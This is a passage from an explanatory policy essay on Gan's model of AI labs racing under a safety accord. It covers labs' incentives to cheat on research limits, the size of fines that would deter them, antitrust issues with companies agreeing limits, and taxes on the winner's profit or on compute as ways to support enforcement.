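Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the Accord, because each would still gain as much by speeding up. The Accord's audits could make AI safer by getting labs to do more safety work, as in the third row of the table. They might also make safety research more productive, but labs would then speed up, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement. Making the four steps compulsory wouldn't slow the race, since a company could pass every audit at any speed. The model doesn't assess how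 well the audits would work.

Gan finds that one other policy, having every lab publish all its discoveries about capabilities immediately, slows labs as much as the best common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and anything they published would also help foreign rivals.

### Cheating and competition law

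A limit on research gives each lab a reason to cheat. The milder rule delays AI by a year and allows each of the three labs to put 7.7% of its computing into research. If one lab secretly puts in 25%, it finishes about eight months ahead, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 47%. Its extra speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, but the other labs bear most of the added risk. By Gan's equations, cheating raises the cheating lab's expected payoff by about 7%.

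A lab could gain far more by breaking the strict rule. It could finish almost three years ahead by putting just 3% of its computing into research, which would raise its expected payoff by about 70%. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect a lab using 3% of its computers for prohibited work than one using 25%.

Gan doesn't consider fines, but the same equations give the size they would need to be to deter cheating. If the government always caught cheats, a fine of about 6% of the company's eventual value would be enough under the milder rule and about 42% under the strict one. If it caught only half of them, the fines would have to be twice as large. The government would also have to collect the money from a company that might by then control the most capable AI in the world, so stopping the training run early would be a safer penalty.

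Competition law complicates a limit that companies agree on among themselves. Under the Accord, the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards", and Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance gives some leeway to joint research and standard-setting, which officials judge case by case on whether they do more good than harm. Gan thinks the law could distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output. But Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, and companies that meet to discuss how fast to train models will find it easy to discuss prices too.

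If Congress imposed the limit, the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything, which would remove most of the problem. A tax has the same advantage because it slows all of them down while letting each company decide for itself how to respond to a higher price.

### Using a tax to support a limit

A tax on the prize could make a common rule easier to enforce, because a lab that cheats has less to win. If the government took part of the winner's extra profit and left the losers alone, the lab that secretly put 25% of its computing into research under the milder rule would fare like this:

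| Tax on the winner's extra profit | Change in expected payoff from cheating |
|---|---|
| None | +7% |
| 30% | +3% |
| Two thirds | −3% |

A 30% tax alone does fairly little to slow a race, but here it halves the temptation to cheat. These figures also come from Gan's equations, and they assume that the lab wants money. If the lab wants power instead, the rule needs inspectors who can stop it.

A compute tax would help inspectors enforce a limit on research, because the government would need the same records for both. It would have to know which companies had the chips, how many they were running and what for. A company that underreported its training would be breaking tax law as well as the limit, and tax agencies already have auditors and penalties for that. Faivre and Cen recommend using AI taxes alongside other rules, partly because the revenue could pay for oversight that governments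 now struggle to fund.

Under a speed limit, a developer could still skip safety tests to save money. A safety levy would make skipping them expensive.

Taxes are also easier to pass. The Senate can approve a tax bill by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while a limit on research would usually need 60 of its 100 votes. Congress could start with a modest tax on large training runs. The tax wouldn't slow developers much, but if Congress later had the votes for a limit, the government would already know who was training what.
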